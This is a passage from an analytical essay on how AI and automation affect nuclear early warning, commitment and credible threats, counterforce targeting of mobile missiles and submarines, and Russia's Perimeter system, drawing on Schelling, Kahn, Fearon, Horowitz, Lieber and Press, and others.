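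These results may not apply to nuclear warning, because the advice in both aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas a nuclear warning system would nearly always report correctly that nothing was happening. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Improving a warning system could therefore make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. However, operators might trust the system less because reporting a nuclear attack is so serious. Horowitz and Kahn refer to research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions grew more serious.

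### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz proposes a three-stage model of how trust in a new technology changes. At first, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is most likely. In the second stage, the "trust gap", the technology has improved but people trust it less than it deserves, perhaps after accidents. Finally, knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance, which he calls calibration. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability, because overconfident militaries might hand early-warning tasks to software that is not ready for them.

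Too little trust in machines can also do harm. If a program could show that a warning was false, officers who ignored the program would lose that protection. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Officers might also dismiss a warning of a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm and a person make mistakes lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly. Watch officers would see many mistakes where most alarms are false, so they might soon stop trusting the system.

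Horowitz suggests that slight doubts about an effective algorithm could guard against automation bias in missile warning. This fits the base-rate example, in which even a good system's alarms deserve suspicion.

Horowitz presents the model as a simplification and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. Nuclear warning raises a more serious difficulty with the third stage, because calibration depends on experience and watch officers experience only quiet days and false alarms. They can learn how often the software errs in peacetime, but not how well it would recognise an attack. Training can teach them the software's known weaknesses, but it relies on simulations.

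### The case for AI in early warning

Some specialists think that AI could nevertheless make early warning more accurate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) attributes this argument to Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, among others. It adds that AI would reduce the chance of missing a real attack, an error that could help a nuclear first strike succeed.

Agahi gives two practical examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software judges whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. This would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Both are meant to lower the false-alarm rate, which matters most in the base-rate example.

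Lin is more even-handed. He thinks AI could help officers resolve conflicting signals faster, but could also make false indications of attack more likely in some circumstances. He lists six conditions that make a nuclear application of AI less risky, and considers an application more advisable the more conditions it meets. Two warning tasks differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Lin's condition | Spotting a faulty sensor | Judging that an attack has begun |
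|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually, unless the software dismisses a working sensor during an attack | No |
| Businesses use AI for something similar | Yes | No |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | A few minutes at most |
| People can check the output against known facts | Yes, by testing the sensor | Often only after the deadline for a decision |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Only if the military keeps a separate way to assess attacks |
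| Something else can prevent the worst outcome | Yes, other sensors | Only if people outside the system can stop a launch |

Leaving the final decision to a person does not by itself satisfy the last condition. Lin imagines a chain in which software does everything from processing sensor data to recommending a response to the national leader. A human is formally in the loop but has only the information the software provides. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* extends this concern to conventional sensors and intelligence tools, which could give leaders false confidence in what they know before any missile warning arrives.

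Lin also argues that assessing the risk of AI in nuclear command requires considering the forces under that command. A country without missiles in vulnerable fixed silos, for example, would have less reason to launch on warning. Lin takes no position on whether to scrap such missiles, but his point suggests that a government could make false alarms less dangerous without improving its warning software.

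In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, provided that people do not surrender their judgement to machines. Messmer similarly wrote in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understood the risks better.

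In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) updated their argument's account of policy in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They said nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including using AI to protect command systems from cyberattack. They also saw modest progress on human control of nuclear weapons, a principle that China had publicly endorsed alongside the United States in November 2024. Neither development tests their earlier claim that AI could improve early warning. If the Pentagon's priorities stay the same, evidence from working American systems may be slow to arrive.

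## How a machine can make a threat or promise binding

An officer who can dismiss a false alarm can also decide not to retaliate against a real attack. The human judgement that makes a nuclear force safer therefore gives a rival some reason to doubt that the state would carry out its threats.

Some threats are hard to believe whether or not a machine is involved. Suppose a government threatens nuclear war if its rival seizes a disputed province. Once the rival has seized it, carrying out the threat would probably bring nuclear retaliation, which would be worse than losing the province. The government would do better to accept the loss, and the rival can work this out in advance. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) wrote that such threats have a "built-in implausibility". He listed four remedies. The threatener can put up a forfeit that he will lose by backing down,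 leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, appear to be irrational, or bind himself irrevocably, for example by using a machine.

### Giving up control

One of the two answers Schelling (1960) gave to the puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict* is to remove the choice beforehand. A government that says only that it may respond admits that it still has a choice, and invites its rival to guess what it will prefer when the time comes. Schelling described the American troops in Western Europe as a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would involve them at once and bring the United States into the war whether or not it wanted to fight.

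The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Schwartz and Horowitz compare an automated launch system to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver must then swerve or crash. But the trick fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, and if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

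Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, saw the same difficulty in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a computer, connected to hundreds of sensors, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. A more ambitious version would also punish lesser Soviet acts named on a published list. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine with its own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

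Schelling's other answer is "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the threat is hard to believe. Rocking the boat is more convincing, because it may tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling's ideal device was a black box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day, with known odds of starting a total war. Its owner could not stop it until the rival complied. In a footnote, Schelling added that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the device is. A rival who knows that the owner cannot stop the box has less reason to hold out in the hope that the owner will lose his nerve. This is an early version of the commitment account, and it suggests that automation could sometimes shorten a crisis.

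An automated launch system can work in both ways. Its trigger makes a response more certain if the rival crosses the line, and its errors create some risk of war for both sides even if the rival does not.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. A leader ties his hands by exposing himself to a penalty that applies only if he fails to follow through. For example, he can make a public vow that voters would punish him for breaking. Fearon calls this punishment an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. He can't recover the money whatever happens later, so spending it shows how much he cares about the dispute but doesn't penalise him for backing down.

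In Fearon's formal model, leaders never bluff when they signal by tying hands or sinking costs. They do better on average by tying hands, but this creates a greater risk of war. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) counts automatic commitment among five tools for tying hands that scholars have discussed since Schelling, but he argues that states avoid using it.

In Fearon's model, a leader can still break a vow and suffer politically for it. A launch system that nobody can override removes the option of backing down, so Fearon's results support the commitment account only by analogy.

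Automation can also help a state sink costs, which means showing its determination by using up resources it can't recover. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) proposes systems that assess how determined a government is and automatically take an action of matching cost, such as expending ammunition without causing casualties. The government would decide in advance which action goes with each level of determination. Such a system would commit the state to signaling honestly, but not to fighting.

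### The five parts of a commitment

The table below applies the five parts of a commitment structure to four ways of organising a nuclear response.

| | Human launch order | Advance delegation to officers | Automated trigger with a veto | Automated trigger without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The leader, by reputation | Officers, by their orders | The state, unless someone uses the veto | The state, once the system is on |
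| To do what | Whatever the leader has threatened | Use the weapons that the orders cover | Launch a programmed strike | Launch a programmed strike |
| On what trigger | The leader's judgement | Conditions in the orders, as officers interpret them | Sensor readings that fit a rule | Sensor readings that fit a rule |
| Who can revoke it | The leader, until launch | The leader, while communications last, or an officer who refuses | Whoever holds the veto, while time remains | Nobody after the trigger |
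| What rivals can observe | Speeches and alerts | Doctrine and exercises, but seldom the orders | Sensors and tests, but not how people would use the veto | Sensors and tests, but not the lack of an override |

Delegation to officers makes a threat more credible if the officers are less afraid of retaliation than the leader is. It can also weaken the threat, because an officer may refuse to carry it out. Schelling observed that a person with delegated authority may not be able to reproduce the decision that a president or cabinet would have reached. The Soviet Perimeter system is an example of delegation despite its nickname, "Dead Hand", since it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker.

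A person with a veto can stop a false launch, but can also stop a genuine response. The crew in one of the Patriot shootdowns had a minute to use its veto and did not, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A national leader would have far stronger reasons than a missile crew to stop a launch, so a rival might expect the leader to use the veto even after a real violation. The veto could therefore weaken the threat without preventing a false launch, if rivals assume the leader would never let the machine respond to a real violation but its operators defer to it during a false alarm.

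Schwartz and Horowitz note that even when people cannot veto a strike, they still have to design the system and switch it on. The leader chooses earlier, before anyone has done what would trigger a strike, when the harm from a nuclear war is still hypothetical.

### What a believable threat requires

Two probabilities help to compare these arrangements. The response probability, *p*, is the chance that the threatened action occurs if the rival crosses the red line. The false-fire probability, *q*, is the chance that the action occurs even though the rival has not crossed it. Both cover the whole period that the threat is in force. The calculation below is a numerical example of a model Schelling published in 1960.

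Let the disputed province be worth 10 to each side, and let a war cost each side 1,000. The target of the threat gets nothing if it concedes. If it resists, it gains 10 unless war follows. When *q* is zero, the target does better to concede if:

10(1 − p) − 1,000p < 0

p > 10/1,010, or about 1%

A threat may need little credibility, but the minimum rises with the stake. If the province were worth 500 to the target, *p* would have to exceed 500/1,500, or about 33%.

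The threatener has a different problem. If the target concedes, the threatener gains 10 unless the machine fires by mistake, so the threat is worth making only if:

10(1 − q) − 1,000q > 0

q < 10/1,010, or about 1%

According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn reported that most people preferred a force vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable force with a 1% risk of accidental war.

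The target also has to consider what happens after it concedes. If the machine stays on, the target still faces a false launch, and its expected result from conceding falls from zero to −1,000q. It now concedes only if:

−1,000q > 10(1 − p) − 1,000p

p > (10 + 1,000q)/1,010

For the threat to work, the chance that the machine fires if the target resists (*p*) has to exceed the chance that it fires if the target concedes (*q*) by about one percentage point. When *q* is 0.5%, the threshold for *p* rises from about 1% to about 1.5%. A target that expects the machine to fire almost as often either way has no reason to concede. Schelling made the same point when he wrote that a threat of massive destruction may work only with an implicit promise of "nondestruction" if the enemy complies, a promise that a mistaken firing would break.

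False firing has the opposite effect if conceding ends the danger, because the target can escape the risk by giving way, as the companion in the boat can by picking up the oars. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make a government more likely to back down. Any risk that both sides run before the target can decide makes no difference, because the target cannot avoid it by conceding, so the target's threshold in Schelling's own model does not change when he adds inadvertent firing.

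The next table gives four examples in which the machine stays on after a concession. The probabilities are illustrative, and the target estimates them correctly. The threatener's result would be zero if it made no threat.

| Arrangement | p | q | Target's best choice | Threatener's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who would probably not respond | 0.5% | 0% | Resist | −5 |
| Machine with few errors | 50% | 0.5% | Concede | +5 |
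| Machine with more errors | 50% | 2% | Concede | −10 |
| Machine with more errors and a usable veto | 2.5% | 2% | Resist | −25 |

In the third row, the threatener makes a credible threat and gains the province, but would have done better to make no threat. Even if an experiment found that people back down when faced with such a machine, it would not show that a government would be wise to build one.

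The length of the threat also matters, because the risk of a mistaken strike accumulates. A machine with a 0.01% chance of firing by mistake on any given day has about a 0.14% chance of doing so over a two-week crisis. After 100 days the chance is about 1%, and the expected loss from an error offsets the value of the province. On these numbers, a government might gain by switching the system on briefly but would lose by leaving it on permanently. A crisis could also raise the daily risk, since more military activity creates more chances for sensor errors.

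### When the rival crosses the line anyway

War can also begin when every part of the machine works as designed, because the rival may cross the line in spite of the threat. Schelling allowed for a rival that never receives the threat, has already committed itself to act, values the stake more than the threatener supposed, or loses control of its own troops.

If the machine is certain to respond, the threatener loses on average once the chance of such a failure exceeds about 1%. If the chance of a response, *p*, is 2%, the threat is still worth making with a failure chance of up to one in three. Both figures assume the machine never fires by mistake. Schelling concluded that the best threat is barely large enough to persuade the target. Making the response certain would be a serious mistake over a province worth 10, because the threat already works without certainty, and certainty would make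 every misunderstanding fatal.

An engineer could reduce *p* by adding a random draw to the program, so that it launched on only a small fraction of triggers. This would reduce false launches in the same proportion, but the rival would have to take another piece of software on trust.

Much of the speed account concerns *q*, the chance of an attack when nobody has crossed a red line. Vetoes that expire too soon and untested interactions between machines both raise it. The false alarms and automation bias described earlier also raise it, even in slow systems. The commitment account concerns *p* and who believes it. Which account is stronger depends on the case. If automation raised *p* from 0.5% to 50% and *q* only from zero to 0.5%, its main effect would be on what rivals dared to do. If rivals ignored the announcement while *q* rose to 2%, the main effect would be a greater risk of accidental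 war.

A more sensitive trigger makes the machine more likely to fire in response to a real attack, but also more likely to fire on a false alarm. The model leaves out part of the argument that automated strike systems speed up crises, because its target can only concede or resist, whereas a real government might try to destroy the machine before it could fire.

### Proving what software will do

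A machine can commit a state in a rival's eyes only if it is observable, hard to revoke and correctly triggered. Herman Kahn had a longer list of requirements for a deterrent, which he thought should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A machine cannot easily be both inexorable and controllable, because an owner who controls it can call off the response. Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine largely because it was not controllable, writing that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

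A reliable trigger is harder to design for some threats than for others. Sensors can detect five nuclear explosions fairly easily. Kahn's machine for punishing lesser acts would need a computer that was "well-informed" about world affairs and a detailed list of everything the Soviet Union must not do. Compellence is harder still, because a machine meant to force an army out of a province would have to detect the withdrawal before switching itself off, and a partial or disputed withdrawal could leave both sides in danger.

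A rival cannot easily observe the commitment because the important part of it is software. Satellites let the rival see troops on a border and count missile silos, but a silo that waits for a president's order can look exactly like one connected to an automatic trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar problem with civilian computing. Nuclear inspectors can tell an energy programme from a weapons programme partly by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguished permitted from prohibited computations.

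A government could show its rival the strike system's code, but the rival would need to know that the real system was running the same code. The government would also have reasons to refuse because, as Schelling noticed, evidence of a commitment may help an enemy defeat it. A rival that knew the exact trigger could stop just short of it or attack the sensors it depended on.

Showing that a commitment is irrevocable is even harder, because the owner would have to prove to its rival that no override exists, such as a general's hidden switch or a password kept by an engineer. The owner could also change the program as soon as the inspectors left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses hardware that could guarantee how an AI chip behaves, and whether it might work in military systems such as drones. The open questions include how to turn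 an arms-control commitment into a rule that the hardware can check, how to verify compliance without exposing the rest of the system, and how to stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war begins.

Machines could in principle make promises of restraint binding, as well as threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make the feared action difficult or impossible afterwards. Software that blocked a first strike could be such a guarantee, but only if its owner could not remove it in a crisis.

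A machine's past behavior is weak evidence that it would carry out a threat or enforce a promise of restraint. When a threat works, the machine never has to respond, so the rival does not learn whether it would have. A promise of restraint applies every day, but when no attack comes, the rival cannot tell whether the software prevented one or the government never wanted one.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by testing the system, announcing it publicly or describing it to the rival in private. A test would show that the machine can launch, but not that its owner was unable to stop it. A public announcement would create Fearon's audience cost by putting the leader's reputation at stake, but the rival would then be relying partly on the leader's word, which the machine was supposed to replace. Still, their argument requires only that the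 rival thinks the claim has some chance of being true, and in the example of the province a small chance is enough.

### A secret device, a bluff and a hidden override

A secret device has real values of *p* and *q* but, like the secret pre-delegation described earlier, adds danger without deterring anyone. In an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg recalls that the Soviet leader in the film *Dr. Strangelove* has installed a doomsday machine before revealing it. By the time the Americans learn of it, a rogue commander has already sent the bomber that will set it off. A government might still want a secret device to ensure it could retaliate, but the device would not serve as a threat.

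A government can bluff by announcing a system it has not built. If the rival believes the announcement, the government gets the benefit of a high *p* with no risk that the machine will fire by mistake. The rival might still react dangerously, for instance by putting its own missiles on alert. But a bluff this easy would tempt every government, so rivals would have good reason to discount all such announcements. This is consistent with Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff in his model, although he acknowledged that the logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

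The owner would do best with a hidden override, because the rival would think that nobody could stop the launch, while the leader could still cancel a mistaken one. Any government would prefer this arrangement, so its rivals should suspect an override in every system that supposedly lacks one. Suppose a machine would respond to a violation 50% of the time, but the rival thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader has a secret switch and would always use it. The rival's estimate of *p* then falls to 5%. That is still enough to win a province worth 10 to the rival. If the province is worth 500 to the rival, *p* would have to exceed about 33%, so the rival would assume the threat was a bluff and defy it. If there were in fact no switch, this would carry a 50% chance of nuclear war.

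## Fear of a disarming strike and the case for automatic retaliation

A government that does not plan to seize a neighbour's province may still want an automatic trigger, because it may fear that an enemy could destroy its nuclear weapons, or kill the people who can order their use, before it could retaliate. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim with nothing to fire back, and a decapitation strike kills the victim's leaders.

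States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting missiles in reinforced silos), hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that new technology is undermining the first two methods. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, adds that arms reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third.

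Lieber and Press's clearest evidence is that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker fired one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would have survived in 1985 but only about 20 in 2017. A second warhead for each silo would reduce the 20 to about two, if the warheads failed independently. During the Cold War, a first warhead that missed could destroy or deflect the second when it exploded. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press think this problem has gone because modern warheads fail by malfunctioning on the way, not by exploding in the wrong place.

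### From detection to strike

None of this requires AI, because silos don't move. AI could matter more for mobile missiles, which Russia and China rely on heavily. To destroy them, an attacker would have to complete six steps:

1. Search the areas where the launchers might be, using satellites, drones and ground sensors.
2. Distinguish the launchers from ordinary trucks and decoys.
3. Follow each launcher as it moves or goes under cover.
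4. Send its position to a weapon within range.
5. Hit the launcher before it has moved too far.
6. Do all this to every launcher before any of them can fire.

AI would help most with the first three steps. Horowitz describes how algorithms could combine data from many sensors quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition still had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think the United States could now do much better, with improved radar satellites, drones and faster data processing.

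The fifth step is difficult even with perfect tracking, because a launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Some simplified geometry shows how much the delay matters. If the launcher can go in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time since the weapon last received its position:

minimum number of warheads = (launcher speed × delay / destructive radius)², rounded up

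Suppose the launcher travels at 40 km/h and a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km. After two minutes, one warhead is enough, but the attacker needs at least three after ten minutes and at least 25 after 30 minutes. The attacker would actually need more because the circles of destruction overlap, but could need fewer where there are few roads.

A more detailed RAND model, reported by Geist and Lohn, gives similar results. If the flight time is ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads to destroy each launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work, which would make the threat more credible.

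Software that recognises a launcher in a second instead of a minute saves only 59 seconds, so an attacker would save more time by moving its weapons closer. But the other side would probably notice the move, and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn add that the opportunity to attack might last only minutes, which would put the attacker under pressure too. They suggest that states could reduce the danger through verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a minimum distance from each other's launchers.

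### Why one surviving missile matters

The sixth step may be the hardest. The table gives the chance that no launcher survives, assuming attacks on different launchers succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | No survivors out of 10 | No survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would probably disarm a state with ten launchers, but would almost certainly fail to disarm one with 100. This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which they would not in practice. A decoy that worked against the attacker's software once might work everywhere, and many launchers would then survive together.

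The size of the target country also matters. Lieber and Press analysed how well American sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but, as Ludvik points out, they acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Horowitz argues that an attacker would need to track launchers all over such a country at once, while the defender did everything possible to hide them. He thinks so many things could go wrong that most attackers would hesitate.

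Lieber and Press use the same arithmetic to argue that treaties cutting only nuclear weapons leave an attacker with fewer targets to destroy, while the sensors and conventional weapons that threaten those targets keep improving. They draw the controversial conclusion that the United States should avoid further reductions and improve its own counterforce weapons, though they concede that this could provoke arms races.

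*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' reply that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. An attacker with a 90% chance of complete success still faces a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear powers, but that no crisis between them has ended in one. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography, so it is weak evidence that the vulnerable arsenals themselves deterred anyone.

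These replies help explain why an attacker might hold back, but they are less reassuring to a government that expects to be attacked. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. A government that believes its missiles are exposed will feel the same pressure to fire them early whether or not it is right.

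### Submarines and decoys

Missile submarines are the usual answer to such fears, because they can hide in the open ocean. An enemy would have its best chance of finding them in narrow waters they have to cross, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Sensors there could detect a passing submarine, and underwater drones might then follow it. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, has tried to train software to track objects at sea better than people can.

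Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ludvik replies that this doesn't show how vulnerable submarines are now. The current data are secret, so outsiders have little evidence for judging that.

Horowitz doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough to threaten missile submarines. A drone would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection and last long enough to stay with its target, but small drones carry little power. Reporting what it found would also be difficult, because most radio signals fade quickly in seawater. Even watching the known chokepoints would require a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

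AI could also help a state hide its retaliatory forces. At one of the RAND workshops for Geist and Lohn's paper, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that most machine-learning systems are inherently open to manipulation. Changes too subtle for a person to see can make software misclassify an image, sometimes even when the deceiver has no access to the software. A state might use similar methods to disguise its launchers or make decoys more convincing. Geist developed the case for deception in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, where he argues that AI could thicken the fog of war.

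Deception favours a state hiding its forces in one respect, because the state only has to leave an attacker unsure of having found them all. But it cannot test its decoys against the enemy's secret software, so it may still fear a disarming strike even if the decoys work. The same techniques might persuade an aggressor that it could fool a rival's warning system, which would make a first strike more tempting.

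In spring 2026, Horowitz judged it unclear whether AI-driven surveillance would undermine second-strike forces on land or at sea. He warned that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expected. Faster progress in AI alone would help more with recognition and planning than with the remaining obstacles, such as battery life, undersea communication and the time a weapon takes to arrive.

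### What a fearful government can do

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate has several options, and they do not all solve the same problem.

| Response | What the government fears losing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Its missiles | A false alarm starts a war |
| Advance delegation to officers | Its leaders or communications | An officer misjudges the situation |
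| Crewless nuclear carriers | Its missiles, submarines or bombers | Nobody is aboard to notice a mistake |
| Automatic retaliation | Its leaders or communications | The trigger is false, or nobody can stop the response |

Automatic retaliation does not protect missiles from attack, so it is useless if an enemy has destroyed the whole force. A government whose launchers have become easier to track therefore has more reason to launch on warning or build new kinds of carriers than to automate retaliation after an attack. A machine that fires on warning could address both fears, but it would combine the dangers in the first and last rows.

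Russia has responded partly by relying on early launch. Geist and Lohn write that Moscow once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and depend on mobile ones. Its leaders then seem to have become worried that the United States could track the mobile missiles, and they invested in a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Its silos would probably not survive an attack without active defences, so Russia would have a strong incentive to fire the missiles while the attack was still under way.

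Poseidon, a crewless underwater vehicle, is a more unusual response. Russian television revealed it in November 2015 by showing a secret briefing slide, and most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide described a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of up to 10,000 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. A submarine would release it, and it would steer itself around American defences to the coast. Horowitz reports disagreement about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

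Poseidon is slow for a nuclear weapon. It would take more than two days to travel its full range at top speed, and more than four at the 100 km/h that Geist and Lohn consider plausible. This makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missile silos but a possible means of retaliation after one. Leaders would have days to change their minds, but might have no reliable way to recall it. The main danger in this case comes from the difficulty of revoking an order, which is central to the commitment account, rather than from machine speed.

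Crewless aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons could also make a small nuclear power more secure. Horowitz suggests that they would be harder to catch at their bases if they could stay out for months. A state that felt safer might have less reason to launch early. But the craft might have accidents during a crisis, with nobody on board to make a judgement. The US Air Force chose not to make its B-21 bomber crewless, and the general in charge of its nuclear bombers, Robin Rand, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

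### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues base their account of it partly on interviews with former Soviet officers. Together with other descriptions, it suggests the following sequence:

1. The leadership switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
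3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system passes launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

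In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) puts the number of officers in the bunker at three. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version, which they call "Dead Hand", but apparently rejected it in favour of one that always required a human. People now use the nickname for the version with the officers, which may explain some of the confusion.

Other accounts do not mention the officers. The Moscow Times (2020) cited reports of a system that would automatically trigger missile launches. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that Perimeter can ensure a launch even if the regular command system has been destroyed and the crews at the missile units are dead. Three officers in a bunker elsewhere could still make the final decision in that case, so this account does not establish whether a person makes it. Descriptions also differ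 on whether losing contact with the leadership is enough to trigger the system or whether the sensors must also detect a nuclear explosion.

The evidence that Perimeter exists is stronger than the evidence about how automatic it is. Ryabikhin, a Russian specialist who served in the Soviet air force, dates its introduction to 1986, citing the Defence Ministry's website. The commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service. Horowitz nevertheless notes disagreement about whether it was ever fully deployed. Claims that it now uses AI come from Russian media and unconfirmed reports. The officers' interviews are recollections of a secret programme, but they support the version with a human decision better than press reports support the automatic one.

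If that version is right, Perimeter automates the transfer of authority and leaves the decision to retaliate to people. An American planner in the 1980s would have had to guess what three officers would do after an hour without contact from Moscow.

### Waiting out a doubtful warning

The first argument for such a system is that assured retaliation removes much of the gain from killing an enemy's leaders, because their deaths would not prevent a response. The second is that it gives those leaders less reason to act on a warning that may be false. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground, attributes the second argument to Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, who described the system as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified information.

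Suppose a leader receives an alarm that has only a 1% chance of being real, as in the earlier example of a warning system. Launching at once would mean a 99% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting avoids that risk, but if the alarm is real, the leader may die before giving an order. If the leader trusts Perimeter to retaliate, waiting weakens the country's deterrent much less. A machine could therefore slow a crisis down, contrary to what the speed account predicts.

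The second benefit does not require the enemy to know about the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, which undermined its value as a deterrent but could still have made Soviet leaders more patient. According to *America Needs a Dead Hand* (Air University, 2019), after Washington learned of the system, the United States signalled in its doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If Perimeter influenced that decision, the first benefit was real as well, but the article offers no evidence that it did.

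Both benefits depend on having missiles that can survive an attack. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* quotes an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's rocket forces. He reportedly described Perimeter as modernised, yet said Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe. He evidently did not think the improved retaliatory system made it safe for Russia to wait for an attack.

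Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, so it is less likely to be triggered by a false alarm than a system that responds to warnings of approaching missiles. It also requires a loss of communications, but this adds less protection than it seems to, because one event could cause both. A nuclear accident at a base, or a single bomb from a third party, might set off the sensors and cut the cables. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College harshly criticised the Soviet system in 2014, largely because of the risk of an accidental launch.

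A cut cable is also poor evidence of an attack's size. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that even a small nuclear strike could threaten the American command system, partly because the president could be a target. After such a strike, surviving leaders might want to limit their response or negotiate a ceasefire but be unable to reach the machine. Geist and Lohn accept that a large automatic response is ideal for deterring a surprise attack, but they call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s.

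### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, argued in their 2019 article that the United States might need an automated system of its own because leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. They called this attack-time compression and warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

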